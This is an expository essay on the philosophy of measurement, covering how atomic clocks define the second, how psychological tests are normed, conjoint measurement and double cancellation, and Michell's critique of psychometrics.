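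Now suppose she sells the same device as a gauge of how nourishing food is. She declares that a certain loaf contains 100 units of nourishment, uses it to mark the dial, and sends copies of the loaf to every grocer in the country. The gauges will all agree, but they will still measure weight, because calibrating and standardizing them did not correct the mistaken coordination between the reading and nourishment.

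### How the world's clocks agree on a second

In physics the three tasks depend on one another, and Tal has studied this dependence in timekeeping. His dissertation, *The Epistemology of Measurement* (2012), treats measuring as a kind of estimation. Scientists describe a physical process with an idealized model, then use the instrument's indications to estimate one of the quantities in that model. Philosophers call this view a model-based account.

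The idealization begins with the unit. Since 1967, a second has been defined as 9,192,631,770 periods of the radiation corresponding to one particular change of energy in a caesium atom. The definition refers to an undisturbed atom. *Caesium Seconds* (2020) explains that no real clock contains one, because nobody can cool an atom to absolute zero or observe it without disturbing it.

Physicists therefore build clocks that come close. In a caesium fountain clock, lasers cool a cloud of atoms and toss it up through a chamber of microwaves. The clock adjusts the microwave frequency until as many atoms as possible respond. There are fewer than 20 such clocks in the world, according to *Fountains of Atoms*, from the US standards institute NIST.

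The frequency that a caesium fountain clock settles on is an indication, and physicists have to correct it for everything that makes real atoms differ from the ideal one. One correction is for gravity, because relativity predicts that clocks run faster at higher altitudes. A perfect caesium clock in Boulder, Colorado, about 1,650 metres up, gains nearly 6 microseconds a year on a perfect one at sea level. Someone who knew nothing of relativity would conclude that one clock was faulty. Timekeepers expect the difference and subtract it, because the official second is defined at sea level.

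No correction is exact, so each laboratory also estimates how far off its clock might still be. According to BIPM, it reports one uncertainty for the clock's instability and another for systematic effects, including gravity. For the best fountain clocks, the total uncertainty is about 1 part in 10¹⁶, or 3 nanoseconds over a year.

Tal argues in *How Accurate Is the Standard Second?* (2011) that physicists judge the accuracy of clocks by comparing them with each other in light of the model of each one, since there is no perfect clock to check them against. Suppose two laboratories both claim an uncertainty of 1 part in 10¹⁶. Their claims are compatible if their corrected clocks differ by about that much, but if the difference is ten times as large, at least one laboratory has overlooked something. This applies to official standards too. NIST reports that when it moved its first fountain clock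 to a new building in 2016, the staff had to restore and test it before it could serve as a standard again.

The time on our phones comes from a larger group of about 450 atomic clocks in some 80 laboratories. BIPM computes an average that gives more weight to more predictable clocks. BIPM (2016) also capped each clock's weight so that a few very stable clocks wouldn't dominate. The average can still drift, so BIPM compares it with the fountains and adjusts its rate. BIPM (2010) limited each monthly adjustment to 7 parts in 10¹⁶, which adds up to less than 2 nanoseconds over a month.

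Committees decide some of this, and could have chosen a different maximum weight, for example. Since 1972, timekeepers have occasionally added a leap second to keep clocks in step with the rotation of the Earth. International Business Times' *World's Timekeepers Vote to Scrap Leap Seconds* (2026) reports that in October 2026 they voted to stop from 2027. Timekeepers have to find out other things, such as whether two fountains agree. Tal, whom *Caesium Seconds* quotes, describes standardization as "interlocking steps of legislation and empirical discovery". He regards Coordinated Universal Time as something people make and keep stable, not as an estimate of a time that exists independently of them. His view is plainly right about leap seconds but harder to accept about the steadiness of the second, which depends on how caesium atoms behave as well as on what committees decide.

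Tal's account also helps with a puzzle about newer clocks, which use light instead of microwaves. According to BIPM's *Projets de résolution* (2026), the best of these optical clocks are up to 100 times more accurate than any clock that realizes the current definition. Yet Scientific American's *Is It Time to Redefine Time?* says that nothing can give a more accurate second than caesium while caesium defines the second. Both can be true because an optical clock can match its own ideal atom more closely than a caesium fountain matches the ideal caesium atom. Physicists can discover this by comparing optical clocks with one another, but they cannot state the length of an optical clock's ticks in seconds more exactly than caesium allows. They hope to agree on a new definition by 2030, although some comparisons between optical clocks are still inconsistent and they have not settled which atom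 to use.

### Why agreement between instruments is not enough

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, supporters of model-based accounts require two kinds of coherence. The assumptions behind a measurement must fit background theory about the attribute, which is meant to ensure that people measure what they intend to. The outcomes must also agree across instruments, environments and models. If they do, we can reasonably attribute them to the thing measured rather than to a quirk of the apparatus.

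Atomic physics gives timekeepers reason to believe that all undisturbed caesium atoms have the same frequency, and they can use relativity to calculate how altitude changes a clock's rate. When they compare separate clocks and correct for such effects, the clocks agree.

Standardization mainly improves agreement between instruments. The earliest thermoscopes were open to the air, so the liquid in them moved with air pressure as well as with warmth. If their makers had built them all to the same specifications, two in the same room would have agreed, but when a storm came both would have shown a change in warmth that had not happened. Comparing more copies would not have exposed the fault, because all of them shared it. To find it, someone had to learn that air has pressure and that this pressure can push liquid up a tube.

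Agreement between instruments is better evidence when they work differently, as Pouillet's thermocouple and alcohol thermometers did, because they are then unlikely to go wrong in the same way. Psychologists often compare questionnaires with other questionnaires, all of which depend on what people are willing and able to say about themselves.

### Turning raw scores into standard scores

Publishers of psychological tests usually standardize them by norming, which means comparing each person's score with the scores of a reference group. Suppose the publisher of the ten-item anxiety questionnaire gives it to 2,000 adults chosen to represent the country, all with the same instructions. Their totals have a mean of 11 and a standard deviation of 5. (The standard deviation is a measure of how widely scores spread around the mean.) The publisher wants a scale with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation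 of 15, like the one for IQ, so she converts each raw total x with the formula

standard score = 100 + 15 × (x − 11) / 5

A total of 18 is 1.4 standard deviations above the mean, so it becomes 121. Any clinic that follows the instructions can now tell a patient how her total compares with those of other adults.

Many publishers use another method. They find what percentage of the reference group scored at or below each total, then assign the standard score that would have the same percentage below it on a bell curve. If a few people in the reference group had very high totals, the two methods might give these results:

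| Raw total | Percentage at or below | Score by the formula | Score by the bell curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50 | 97 | 100 |
| 15 | 84 | 112 | 115 |
| 20 | 93 | 127 | 122 |

The step from 10 to 15 is as large as the step from 15 to 20 under the formula, but about twice as large under the bell curve. Both methods put the scores in the same order, just as mercury and alcohol thermometers put temperatures in the same order, so we cannot use the order to tell which method gets the sizes of the steps right. The publisher could argue for the bell curve if she knew that anxiety itself is distributed that way, but to know that she would already need to measure anxiety on a scale with equal steps.

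She can also complete every step of either method without knowing what the questionnaire measures. The school that judged intelligence by the size of pupils' heads could norm its test too. If ten-year-olds in the reference group have a mean circumference of 54 centimetres and a standard deviation of 1.5, a pupil with a 57-centimetre head scores 130, and on a bell curve about 2% of children score higher. The school could train its teachers to hold the tape the same way, publish separate norms for each age, and report the margin of error. The test would then be well standardized and its scores precise, and a parent who read "130" on a school report might well take it as a measure of intelligence.

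A norm can also hide a change in the attribute. If a country's people grow more anxious over twenty years and the publisher then tests a new reference group, the average adult will score 100 again. A thermometer calibrated against melting ice can detect a general warming, because the ice stays at the same temperature when everything else gets warmer. Norms can still help a clinic with places for only one applicant in twenty to identify the most anxious applicants, provided that the questionnaire measures anxiety.

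### The case for units like those of physics

Some researchers want psychologists to go beyond norms and set up units, as physicists have. The psychometrician Mark Wilson argues that statistical models of test answers can help to construct measurement standards in the sense used by metrologists, the scientists who maintain units and standards. Luca Mari, a metrologist who has written with him, and A. Jackson Stenner, an American reading researcher, have made similar arguments. These researchers would like a child's reading ability to be independent of the choice of test and of other children, just as the length of a table does not depend on which ruler we use or on how long other tables are.

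Their best example is the Lexile scale, which Stenner helped to create and which many American schools use. It measures readers and texts in the same units. A formula rates a text's difficulty from how long its sentences are and how rare its words are. The makers fixed the scale at two points, much as thermometer makers did, by rating a set of first-grade primers at 200 and an encyclopedia at 1200. A child with a reading measure of 1000 should answer about 75% of the questions correctly on a text rated 1000, about 90% on a text rated 750, and about 50% on one rated 1250. These predictions are based on the Rasch model, which relates the chance of a correct answer to the gap between a person's ability and the difficulty of the question.

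This is more ambitious than norming, and it has the important advantage of yielding testable predictions about new material, which a table of norms does not. A publisher can rate a new book before any child has read it, then check whether children understand as much of it as the formula predicts. If they do not, something is wrong with the theory of what makes texts hard. When several publishers link their tests to one scale, a child who changes schools can also keep the same measure.

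Sentence length and word rarity are only signs of difficulty. Suppose an editor splits the sentence "The crops failed because the rain never came" into "The crops failed. The rain never came." The shorter sentences lower the rating, but the reader now has to work out how the two events are connected. The Lexile formula rates John Steinbeck's *The Grapes of Wrath* at 680, below the teenage novel *The Hunger Games* at 810. Defenders of the scale reply that it is meant to rate how hard the sentences are to read, and that teachers should judge the themes for themselves. That is fair, but it narrows the construct. If a school wants to know how well its pupils understand novels, the fact that all its reading tests report in Lexiles doesn't show that they measure this.

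Measuring as physicists do is a reasonable aim for reading, where a theory can make predictions that might fail. It is less promising for concepts that cover many different things. Nancy Cartwright and Rosa Runhardt, whose work the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy surveys, give poverty and social exclusion as examples. They think that putting such a concept on a single scale loses part of its meaning, and that researchers should use several measures, depending on their purpose. For example, a family might have a decent income but no secure home, and anyone who combines the two into one number has to decide how much income makes up for insecure housing.

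### When patients change what they mean

Quality of life raises the same difficulty, and the philosopher Leah McClimans thinks it has no permanent solution. In *Measurement, Hermeneutics and Standardization* she accepts that coordination is circular, and compares it to the way a reader understands the parts of a text through the whole and the whole through its parts. Sometimes the process settles for a while, and people have an instrument they can use to answer all the questions they want to ask for some purpose. They then tend to treat unexpected results as error or bias. McClimans thinks coordination is a constant part of measurement and these settled periods are temporary exceptions, because people revise standards and never manage to standardize some attributes.

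The plans to redefine the second partly support her view. But physicists will choose the new definition so that the second keeps its present length, as nearly as they can tell, and old measurements of time will remain usable, whereas people who revise a quality-of-life questionnaire often want to change what it asks about. *Understanding Patients' Voices*, Walker's review of McClimans's book on the subject, describes epilepsy questionnaires that clinicians had designed. They asked about physical functioning, employment and seizure frequency, but people with epilepsy turned out to be more concerned about stigma and privacy. Better norms would not have helped, because the clinicians had left out much of what mattered.

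McClimans's hardest case is response shift, in which people's answers change because the meaning of the question has changed for them. Patients who are losing their mobility sometimes report that their quality of life is improving. McClimans takes these answers seriously, though for some time researchers dismissed them as mistakes. People who can no longer walk far may spend their time differently and come to enjoy other things, which changes what "quality of life" means to them, and researchers who discard their answers will not learn this.

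Whether she is right depends on what has changed. Suppose a woman rates her satisfaction with her mobility and her friendships from 0 to 10, before and after she loses much of her mobility. At first she cares mostly about getting around, and later mostly about her friends.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Mobility | 8 | 3 |
| Friendships | 4 | 8 |
| Overall, if mobility counts for 70% | 6.8 | 4.5 |
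| Overall, if mobility counts for 20% | 4.8 | 7.0 |

If she rates her life by what she cares about at the time, she gives it 6.8 before and 7.0 afterwards. McClimans is right that neither answer is a mistake. But a researcher would be wrong to subtract one from the other and report a small improvement of 0.2, because the woman's life has become much worse by her earlier priorities and much better by her later ones.

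In other cases the researchers who suspect error have a stronger case. The woman may care about the same things as before but now compare herself with the other patients at her clinic, many of whom are worse off than she is. If so, she may give her life a 7 where she would once have given it a 5, though nothing in it has improved. This is more like measuring with a tape that has stretched, and a researcher who wants to know whether her life has changed should correct for it. A common method is to ask her to rate her earlier life again by her present standards. But her answer depends on how well she remembers that life, and people who have adapted to an illness may remember the time before it as better or worse than it seemed to them then.

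In his dissertation, Tal argues that whether disagreement between instruments is a sign of error or means that they measure different quantities depends on the assumptions in the model. For two clocks at different altitudes, relativity predicts the size of the disagreement. Nobody has a comparable theory of how far a patient's priorities or standards will change in a year. McClimans proposes instead that experts discuss the answers with the patients who gave them, treating what patients say as possibly true but fallible. Patients must be treated as fallible because if every surprising answer counted as a new meaning, no answer could be wrong, and the questionnaire would be as immune to criticism as Bridgman's operations. Conversation can often show why a patient's answer changed. For example, one patient may talk about the time she now spends with her friends, while another may say that at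 least she is not in a wheelchair yet. But these conversations are slow, and a trial with thousands of patients could hold them with only a few.

Researchers may also need different answers for different purposes. Those testing a drug meant to preserve mobility could fix the weights in advance, so that patients who adapt well do not make a useless drug look successful. A doctor who wants to know how a patient's life is going for her now should let her set the weights. Both could use the same standardized questionnaire, but they would have to interpret the responses differently.

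## What makes an attribute a quantity, and how to test for it

The publisher of the anxiety questionnaire had two ways to turn raw totals into standard scores, and the two methods gave steps of different sizes. Asking which method is right assumes that differences in anxiety have sizes, which is not true of every attribute that comes in degrees. A colonel outranks a major and a major outranks a captain, but there is no fact about whether the first gap is twice as large as the second.

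A quantity, such as length, is an attribute whose degrees stand in additive relations, so that differences and ratios between them exist. Military rank is only an ordinal attribute, because its degrees have an order but the differences between them have no comparable sizes. Anxiety might be a quantity, or it might be more like military rank, and psychologists need a way to test which it is.

### Hölder's conditions

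In 1901 the German mathematician Otto Hölder stated axioms for the structure an attribute needs for its degrees to have ratios. Michell (1997), in *Quantitative science and the definition of measurement in psychology*, restates the axioms as five conditions on magnitudes, which are particular degrees of an attribute, such as the length of one table.

1. Any two magnitudes a and b are either equal or differ by a third magnitude c, so that a = b + c or b = a + c.
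2. The order of adding makes no difference: a + b = b + a.
3. Nor does the grouping: a + (b + c) = (a + b) + c.
4. Between any two different magnitudes lies another.
5. There are no gaps. If we split the magnitudes into a lower set and an upper set, some magnitude marks the boundary.

The first condition also defines the order, because a is greater than b when a = b + c. Military rank fails this condition, since no rank added to major gives colonel. The fourth and fifth conditions make a quantity continuous. The number of children in a family fails the fourth, because no number of children lies between two and three, although numbers of children can be added.

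Hölder proved that if an attribute meets all five conditions, the ratio of any two of its magnitudes is a positive real number. For example, the diagonal of a square is longer than one side and shorter than two. Ten diagonals laid end to end are longer than 14 sides and shorter than 15, and a hundred are longer than 141 sides and shorter than 142. The ratio of diagonal to side therefore lies between 1.41 and 1.42, and longer rows narrow the range around the square root of 2, which no fraction equals. At each stage we only put copies together and see which row is longer. Michell defines measurement as discovering or estimating the ratio of a magnitude to a unit of the same attribute.

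Rods make some of the conditions easy to check. If one rod exactly spans two others laid end to end, it must still span them after we swap the two. Such checks can fail. A litre of alcohol mixed with a litre of water makes only about 1.93 litres, so pouring liquids together is an unreliable way to add volumes. No experiment can check the fifth condition directly, because a gap could always be smaller than anything we can detect. Physicists accept it as part of a theory of length that works.

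For some attributes, only the differences meet the conditions for being a quantity. You can't add 3 March to 5 June, but the time between two dates is a quantity, so one interval can be twice as long as another. A psychologist who wants to compare improvements in anxiety only needs differences in anxiety to be quantities.

### Why Campbell doubted that sensations could qualify

The English physicist Norman Campbell thought that all measurement rests on procedures like laying rods end to end. *Norman Campbell's Theory of Fundamental Measurement* (Reese, 1943) sets out his two laws. The first is that people must be able to order things by experiment and identify those that are equal. Mineral hardness fails this test because two minerals may be unable to scratch each other, which suggests that they are equally hard, and yet differ in their power to scratch a third. Campbell concluded that hardness,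 as scratching reveals it, is not a magnitude.

His second law is that people must have a way of combining things that behaves like addition. With a balance, someone can call the weight of any object 1, find another object that balances it, put both in one pan, and call the weight of whatever balances them 2. They can build a scale by continuing this way, without measuring anything else first. Campbell called this fundamental measurement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that electrical resistance also qualifies, because people can connect resistors in series.

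Density does not qualify, since two iron bars together are no denser than one. But Campbell also accepted derived measurement, which relies on laws between fundamental magnitudes, such as the law that mass divided by volume is the same for every piece of iron. He was strict about which laws he accepted. McGrane (2015), in *Stevens’ forgotten crossroads*, reports that he called the Celsius scale arbitrary because its equal divisions were not connected to any law of temperature. Thomson had made much the same complaint about the air thermometer.

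Psychologists had claimed to measure sensations since 1860, when Gustav Fechner proposed a method based on just noticeable differences. Suppose a listener notices that a sound has become louder only when its intensity rises by 10%. Starting from an intensity of 100, she notices steps at 110, 121 and about 133, and every doubling of intensity takes about seven steps. Fechner counted each step as one unit of sensation, so by his measure sensation grows by equal amounts when the stimulus grows by equal ratios, a relation known as Fechner's law.

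The physiologist Johannes von Kries objected in 1882 that sensations do not add, so it is meaningless to call one ten times as intense as another. Fechner replied that if a series contains n equal steps, its total is n times one step by definition. Michell rightly objects that this assumes what Fechner needed to prove. If captain to major and major to colonel are both single promotions, a captain needs two promotions to become a colonel, but it does not follow that the second promotion doubles the difference in rank. Fechner had to show that two equally noticeable steps together make a difference twice as large as one.

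Campbell played a leading part in the British Association's committee on sensation, and he argued that psychologists could use neither of his two kinds of measurement. An experimenter can combine two sounds by playing them at once, but she would still have to show that the sensations add. Derived measurement needs laws, and Campbell thought that no regularity in psychophysics was universal enough to count as a law. Psychologists had shown only that people can put sensations in a consistent order. The physicist J. Guild took the most extreme position, writing that to call their methods measurement "merely debases the coinage of verbal intercourse". According to Reese, however, the committee's final report of 1940 recorded that some members, perhaps all, might change their minds given new facts, though no experimental method then in general use could establish the facts needed.

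Campbell had good reason to doubt Fechner, but his requirement was too strict, because an attribute can have an additive structure even if nobody can combine the objects that have it. Adding water at 20 °C to water at 40 °C does not make water at 60 °C, but temperature is still a quantity. Michell adapts Hölder's axioms for stretches of a line into a test for sensations that requires no combining. Suppose a listener judges that tones A and B differ in loudness by as much as X and Y do, and that B and C differ by as much as Y and Z. If differences in loudness add, A and C must also differ by as much as X and Z. She might judge that they do not, so an experiment can test whether the differences add.

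### Using one attribute to mark off steps in another

In Michell's test, listeners have to judge the sizes of differences directly. In 1964 the psychologist R. Duncan Luce and the statistician John Tukey published a theory that needs only judgments of order. The theory, later called additive conjoint measurement, gives the conditions under which the order of two attributes' joint effects shows that both attributes are quantitative.

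The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the example of a gas, whose volume depends on its temperature and pressure. An amount of gas that fills 1 litre at 200 kelvin and 2 atmospheres will expand to 2 litres if we heat it to 400 kelvin, or if we halve the pressure instead. If we start from 400 kelvin and 2 atmospheres, halving the pressure has the same effect as heating the gas to 800 kelvin. The steps from 200 to 400 kelvin and from 400 to 800 kelvin each have the same effect as halving the pressure from 2 atmospheres to 1, and in that sense they are equal. To find this out, we need to know only whether one volume is larger than, smaller than or equal to another. Luce and Tukey's followers call a series of such equal steps a standard sequence, and it serves the same purpose as a row of equal rods in measuring length.

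These steps are equal differences on Thomson's first temperature scale, which rises with the logarithm of the kelvin temperature, and equal ratios on his second. More generally, Luce and Narens (1983) point out that physicists usually represent such joint effects as products, but that sums of logarithms represent them equally well.

To state the theory exactly, write (a, b) for the joint effect of level a of one attribute and level b of the other. The aim is to find numbers f(a) and g(b) such that

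(a, b) ≥ (a′, b′) exactly when f(a) + g(b) ≥ f(a′) + g(b′)

First, the joint effects must have a consistent order. Second, they must satisfy independence (or single cancellation), which requires that if a₂ has a greater effect than a₁ at one level of b, it does so at every level, and likewise for the levels of b. Third, they must satisfy double cancellation, which requires that if (a₂, b₁) ≥ (a₁, b₂) and (a₃, b₂) ≥ (a₂, b₃), then (a₃, b₁) ≥ (a₁, b₃).

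The other two conditions ensure that there are enough levels and that they are comparable. Solvability requires that some change in one attribute can exactly balance any change in the other, as 400 kelvin balanced the lower pressure. The Archimedean condition requires that no difference is infinitely small compared with another, so that repeated equal steps, however small, will eventually pass any given level. No finite number of observations can fully test either condition.

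If all the conditions hold, f and g exist and are almost unique, as Luce and Tukey proved. We can choose only a zero for each attribute and one unit for both, which means replacing f with αf + β and g with αg + γ, where α is positive. These choices don't change the ratios between differences, so an experimenter who started with only an order can conclude that one step in an attribute is, say, 1.7 times as large as another. The Ferguson Committee had thought that no method in use could establish this for sensations.

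Conjoint measurement became a central part of the representational theory of measurement, which Luce, Patrick Suppes, David Krantz and Amos Tversky set out in *Foundations of Measurement*, beginning in 1971. On this theory, to measure is to map relations among things onto relations among numbers. For example, "longer than" among rods becomes "greater than" among numbers. The theory's supporters agree with Campbell that relations among the things must justify the numbers, which Stevens denied, but they do not require a physical way of adding the things together.

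Philosophers and psychologists still disagree about the theory's value. Michell thinks numbers are themselves ratios between magnitudes, so measuring means finding numbers in the world rather than using them to represent it. McGrane objects that the theory is too abstract for many people outside mathematical psychology and the economics of utility to have used it. In *Measurement theory in the context of scientific enquiry*, Rizza (2025) replies to critics, including Tal, who treat the theory as an implausible procedure for constructing scales. Rizza thinks its purpose is to show how numbers can encode what experimenters find.

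### A table that cannot be additive

One of Rizza's examples is a theory of learning by the American psychologist Clark Hull. On this theory, a rat's performance depends on how long it has gone without food (d), the reward (k) and how much it has already learned (h). In the version that Rizza gives, the order of performances follows the formula

[D(d) + K(k)] × H(h)

where D, K and H are scales for the three factors. Among rats that have learned equally much, hunger and reward should simply add. Suppose an experimenter tests this with three levels of hunger, a₁ to a₃, and three foods that rats like increasingly well, b₁ to b₃. She records how fast the rats run to the food, in centimetres per second, and gets these invented results:

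| | b₁ | b₂ | b₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| a₁ | 10 | 20 | 50 |
| a₂ | 25 | 35 | 58 |
| a₃ | 40 | 60 | 70 |

Speeds rise along every row and down every column, so the table satisfies independence, but the effects of hunger and food cannot be additive. From the top left cell, at 10, one more level of hunger raises the speed to 25 and one better food raises it only to 20, so the lower step in hunger outweighs the lower step in food. From the middle cell, at 35, one more level of hunger raises the speed to 60 and one better food raises it to 58, so the upper step in hunger also outweighs the upper step in food. If the effects were additive, both steps in hunger together would have to outweigh both steps in food. But from 10, two steps in hunger raise the speed only to 40, while two steps in food raise it to 50.

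The algebra shows where double cancellation gets its name. An additive representation would require

f(a₂) + g(b₁) > f(a₁) + g(b₂), because 25 > 20

f(a₃) + g(b₂) > f(a₂) + g(b₃), because 60 > 58

When we add the two lines, f(a₂) and g(b₂) appear on both sides and cancel, which leaves

f(a₃) + g(b₁) > f(a₁) + g(b₃)

This implies that 40 is greater than 50. The argument depends only on which speeds are greater, so no order-preserving rescaling, such as taking logarithms or squares of the speeds, can remove the contradiction.

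If the rats in the bottom left cell had run at 55 instead of 40, the table would have passed. The values 0, 3 and 8 for hunger and 0, 2 and 6 for food would then give sums in the same order as the speeds:

| | b₁ | b₂ | b₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| a₁ | 10 (sum 0) | 20 (sum 2) | 50 (sum 6) |
| a₂ | 25 (sum 3) | 35 (sum 5) | 58 (sum 9) |
| a₃ | 55 (sum 8) | 60 (sum 10) | 70 (sum 14) |

This order gives some information about the sizes of the steps. From 20, the upper step in food raises the speed to 50, while the lower step in hunger raises it only to 35. From 35, the upper step in hunger raises the speed to 60, while the upper step in food raises it only to 58. The upper step in hunger must therefore be larger than the lower one on any additive scale. It could be barely larger or a hundred times as large, because either would fit the order of these nine speeds. With more levels of hunger and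 food, the experimenter could narrow the range of possible ratios.

### What passing and failing show

If the failure is genuine, Hull's rule is wrong for these rats. Hunger could still be a quantity rather than merely ordinal, because two quantities can combine in some other way. For example, fertilizer may help plants that get plenty of water and harm plants that get little. The order of the plants' heights then violates independence, even though litres of water and grams of fertilizer are both quantities. A failed test counts against the joint claim that both attributes are quantities and that their effects add on some scale.

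Passing the double cancellation test in one table of three rows and three columns is weak evidence that an attribute is a quantity. There are 42 ways to order nine different values so that they rise along every row and down every column, and 36 of them satisfy double cancellation, so an ordering picked at random from the 42 would pass six times out of seven. A table with five rows and five columns is a much harder test, because it contains 100 smaller tables of three rows and three columns, all of which have to pass. Even that is not quite enough for a finite table, which must also satisfy further conditions of the same type with longer chains of comparisons.

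Passing also leaves open whether the attributes add or multiply, as the gas example showed. A third attribute can help to settle this. Hull's formula adds hunger and reward and multiplies the sum by learning, so it predicts that giving two rats the same better reward can reverse the order of their performances. This could never happen if all three factors only added or only multiplied. For example, one rat might have a hunger value of 1 and a learning value of 3, and another might have values of 6 and 1. With a reward worth 1, their performances are 6 and 7. With a reward worth 2, they are 9 and 8, so the first rat overtakes the second.

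It is harder to tell whether f measures hunger itself or only the effect of hunger on running. An experimenter could investigate this by pairing hunger with something else, such as how bitter the food must be before a rat refuses it. If the steps in hunger had the same relative sizes in both experiments, she would have the kind of agreement between methods that persuaded people to trust thermometers.

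Some critics reject conjoint measurement altogether. Günter Trendler's 2019 attack starts from the classical doctrine that fundamental measurement requires physical addition (quoted in *Controversies in the theory of measurement in mathematical psychology*). Michell (2019), in *Conjoint measurement underdone*, replies that Trendler confuses standard sequences, which people construct, with series of equal magnitudes, which a quantity contains anyway. Conjoint measurement presupposes only the series of equal magnitudes. This defends the logic well, but anyone who wants actual numbers still has to construct a standard sequence. That would mean bringing rats to exactly the level of hunger that balances a better food, and experimenters have much less control over hunger than Regnault had over the density of air.

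Random error is the most common practical difficulty, because the conditions are exact and all real data contain some error. Even weights break Campbell's laws on a coarse balance, where 100 grams may seem equal to 101, and 101 to 102, although 102 outweighs 100. People who use a balance know how sensitive it is, so they don't conclude that weight is not a quantity.

In the rat experiment, the failure depends on the comparison of 60 with 58. Suppose each speed is an average with a standard error of 2, roughly how far it is likely to be off by chance. The difference between two such averages has a standard error of about 2.8, so a lead of 2 could easily be an accident. If the true speeds were 60 and 61, the table would pass, with values of 0, 3 and 6 for hunger and 0, 2 and 7 for food. Chance can also reverse a comparison in a way that hides a real failure. In a large table, some of the 100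 tests will probably fail by accident, but if the experimenter excuses every failure as an accident, no table can fail.

If researchers rescale data to make them as nearly additive as possible, a statistical test for additivity has to take that choice into account. The rescaling was chosen because it makes departures from additivity small, so finding small departures afterwards is weak evidence of additivity. Birnbaum (1982) criticized a proposal that applied an ordinary test to the rescaled scores as if nobody had adjusted them. Dunn and Anderson, in *The monotonic linear model*, present a procedure for testing whether a rescaling can remove a departure, and say that the lack of such a procedure had kept researchers from using conjoint measurement.

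### What order alone can support

Most psychologists never attempt a conjoint test. They believe that higher scores go with more of the attribute, but they don't know the form of the relation. Suppose two groups of children take a reading course. The median score rises from 20 to 40 in the first group and from 50 to 80 in the second. The second group gained more points (30 against 20), but the first gained more proportionally, since its median doubled while the second group's rose by 60%. If we replaced 20, 40, 50 and 80 with 0, 1, 2 and 3, both groups would gain 1. All of these ways of scoring keep the children in the same order. If the order is all we can trust, we cannot say which group's reading ability improved more.

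Kellen, Davis-Stober, Dunn and colleagues (2021) argue in *The Problem of Coordination and the Pursuit of Structural Constraints in Psychology* that psychology has progressed slowly partly because psychologists fail to acknowledge the coordination problem. To connect a theory with data, psychologists need to specify a function that relates the theoretical concept to what they observe. Kellen and colleagues hold that data alone cannot determine that function, and support this with the history of thermometry.

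The reading course shows why, because two theories predict the same four scores. One is that the course adds the same amount of ability to every child, and the test exaggerates gains among better readers. The other is that better readers gain more ability, and the test registers all gains evenly. Two accounts of mercury and alcohol fitted every thermometer reading in the same way. Testing thousands more children would make the scores more precise but wouldn't show which theory is right. Until someone gives a reason to prefer one function relating ability to scores, the claim that the course helps better readers more has no definite meaning as a claim about ability.

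It can still be meaningful as a claim about scores. Parents may care about points for their own sake if a school admits children who score 75 or more, and the second group did gain more points. Kellen and colleagues' argument applies when a researcher uses the scores to draw conclusions about the ability behind them, which is what most psychological theories are about.

Some comparisons hold under every order-preserving rescaling. If the first group had risen from 20 to 80 while the second rose from 50 to 60, the first would have gained more on any such scale, because its range contains the other's. Dunn and Anderson trace the general distinction to Geoffrey Loftus, who pointed out in 1978 that when researchers don't know how a score relates to memory or attention, they can interpret only some interactions, meaning differences in the size of an effect between groups or conditions. An interaction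 is removable if some rescaling makes the effects equal, as with the original reading scores. If none can, the interaction reflects something about the attribute itself.

Psychologists have developed other methods that rely only on order. In state-trace analysis, a researcher plots scores on one task against scores on another across several conditions. Suppose a change of conditions raises scores on a word test and lowers them on a picture test. This cannot happen if both scores rise with a single underlying attribute, whatever functions relate the scores to it, so at least two attributes must be involved. *Signed difference analysis* describes related work with John Dunn, one of Kellen's co-authors, on models that place unobservable variables between what experimenters change and what they record. However, Ashby and Bamber (2022) generated several types of state-trace plot from the same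 psychological model, so different types of plot need not point to different theories.

Others hope to avoid the difficulty by working with a detailed model of the mental process instead of raw scores. *Bayes Factors for Mixed Models* agrees that psychologists have unjustly ignored coordination but doubts that this advice helps practical researchers. Its example is the drift diffusion model, which converts response times and errors into a drift rate, roughly how fast people take in information. Suppose that blurring the letters lowers older adults' drift rates more than adolescents'. If that interaction is removable, it depends on the scale for drift rates just as the reading result depended on the scale for scores. Using the model helps only if we have some reason to think that equal differences in drift rate are equal differences in something real.

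Researchers can sometimes design a stronger test by adding groups or test dates. The reading study had two of each, and four cells are too few for the scores to violate double cancellation. If the study had included a third group and a third date, the order of the scores could have counted against the idea that the course adds the same amount of ability in every group.

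## Michell's case against psychological measurement

Since 1964 psychologists have been able to test whether an attribute is a quantity using only the order of scores, but few have done so. Joel Michell, of the University of Sydney, has spent decades asking why. He criticises psychometricians, the psychologists who design tests and analyse scores, for assuming that abilities and traits are quantities without ever testing the assumption or admitting that they are making it. He also thinks abilities and traits are probably not quantities. His criticism of psychometricians could be fair even if every trait turned out to be a quantity.

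### An assumption that nobody tests

Michell (2000), in *Normal Science, Pathological Science and Psychometrics*, calls a science pathological when its scientists both accept a hypothesis without seriously testing it and ignore or disguise the fact that they haven't tested it. People can usually correct ordinary mistakes. A woman who says she had breakfast today, forgetting that she skipped it for a medical appointment, will correct herself when reminded. But a patient with Korsakoff's syndrome, a memory disorder, typically won't, because the damage that caused the error also stops him from correcting it. Michell's most dramatic scientific example is Soviet genetics, which Trofim Lysenko's politically motivated theories dominated for decades.

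The untested hypothesis in psychometrics is that attributes such as intelligence and extraversion are quantities. Michell separates the scientific task of finding out whether an attribute is a quantity from the instrumental task of building procedures to estimate its amounts. He thinks psychometricians went straight to the instrumental task. A standard 1968 textbook reported that mental test theory most often specifies an interval scale, which presupposes that differences in ability have comparable sizes. When Michell looked at journals, textbooks and course syllabuses, he found almost nothing on how to check that assumption.

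Psychologists might only have postponed the question of whether psychological attributes are quantities, since for a long time nobody knew how to look for hidden quantities in test results. Michell answers that if they had been waiting for a method, they would have seized on conjoint measurement when Luce and Tukey published it. Instead, they hardly noticed it. A 1982 review that set out to connect intelligence testing with developments in measurement theory didn't mention it. This neglect is better evidence that psychologists were ignoring the question than their earlier silence, which the lack of a method could explain.

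Stevens's definition of measurement as assigning numerals by rule hid the question of whether psychological attributes are quantities, because it counts anyone who tallies correct answers as measuring something. Michell (2008) argues in *Is Psychometrics Pathological Science?* that psychometricians also reversed the reasoning behind Stevens's table of scales. The structure of an attribute should determine how its numbers can be rescaled without losing information. Psychometricians argued instead that test scores must form an interval scale because they routinely rescaled them by the rule x′ = ax + b. By that reasoning, the Mohs scale of hardness, which only ranks minerals, would become an interval scale if geologists agreed to rescale it only by that rule.

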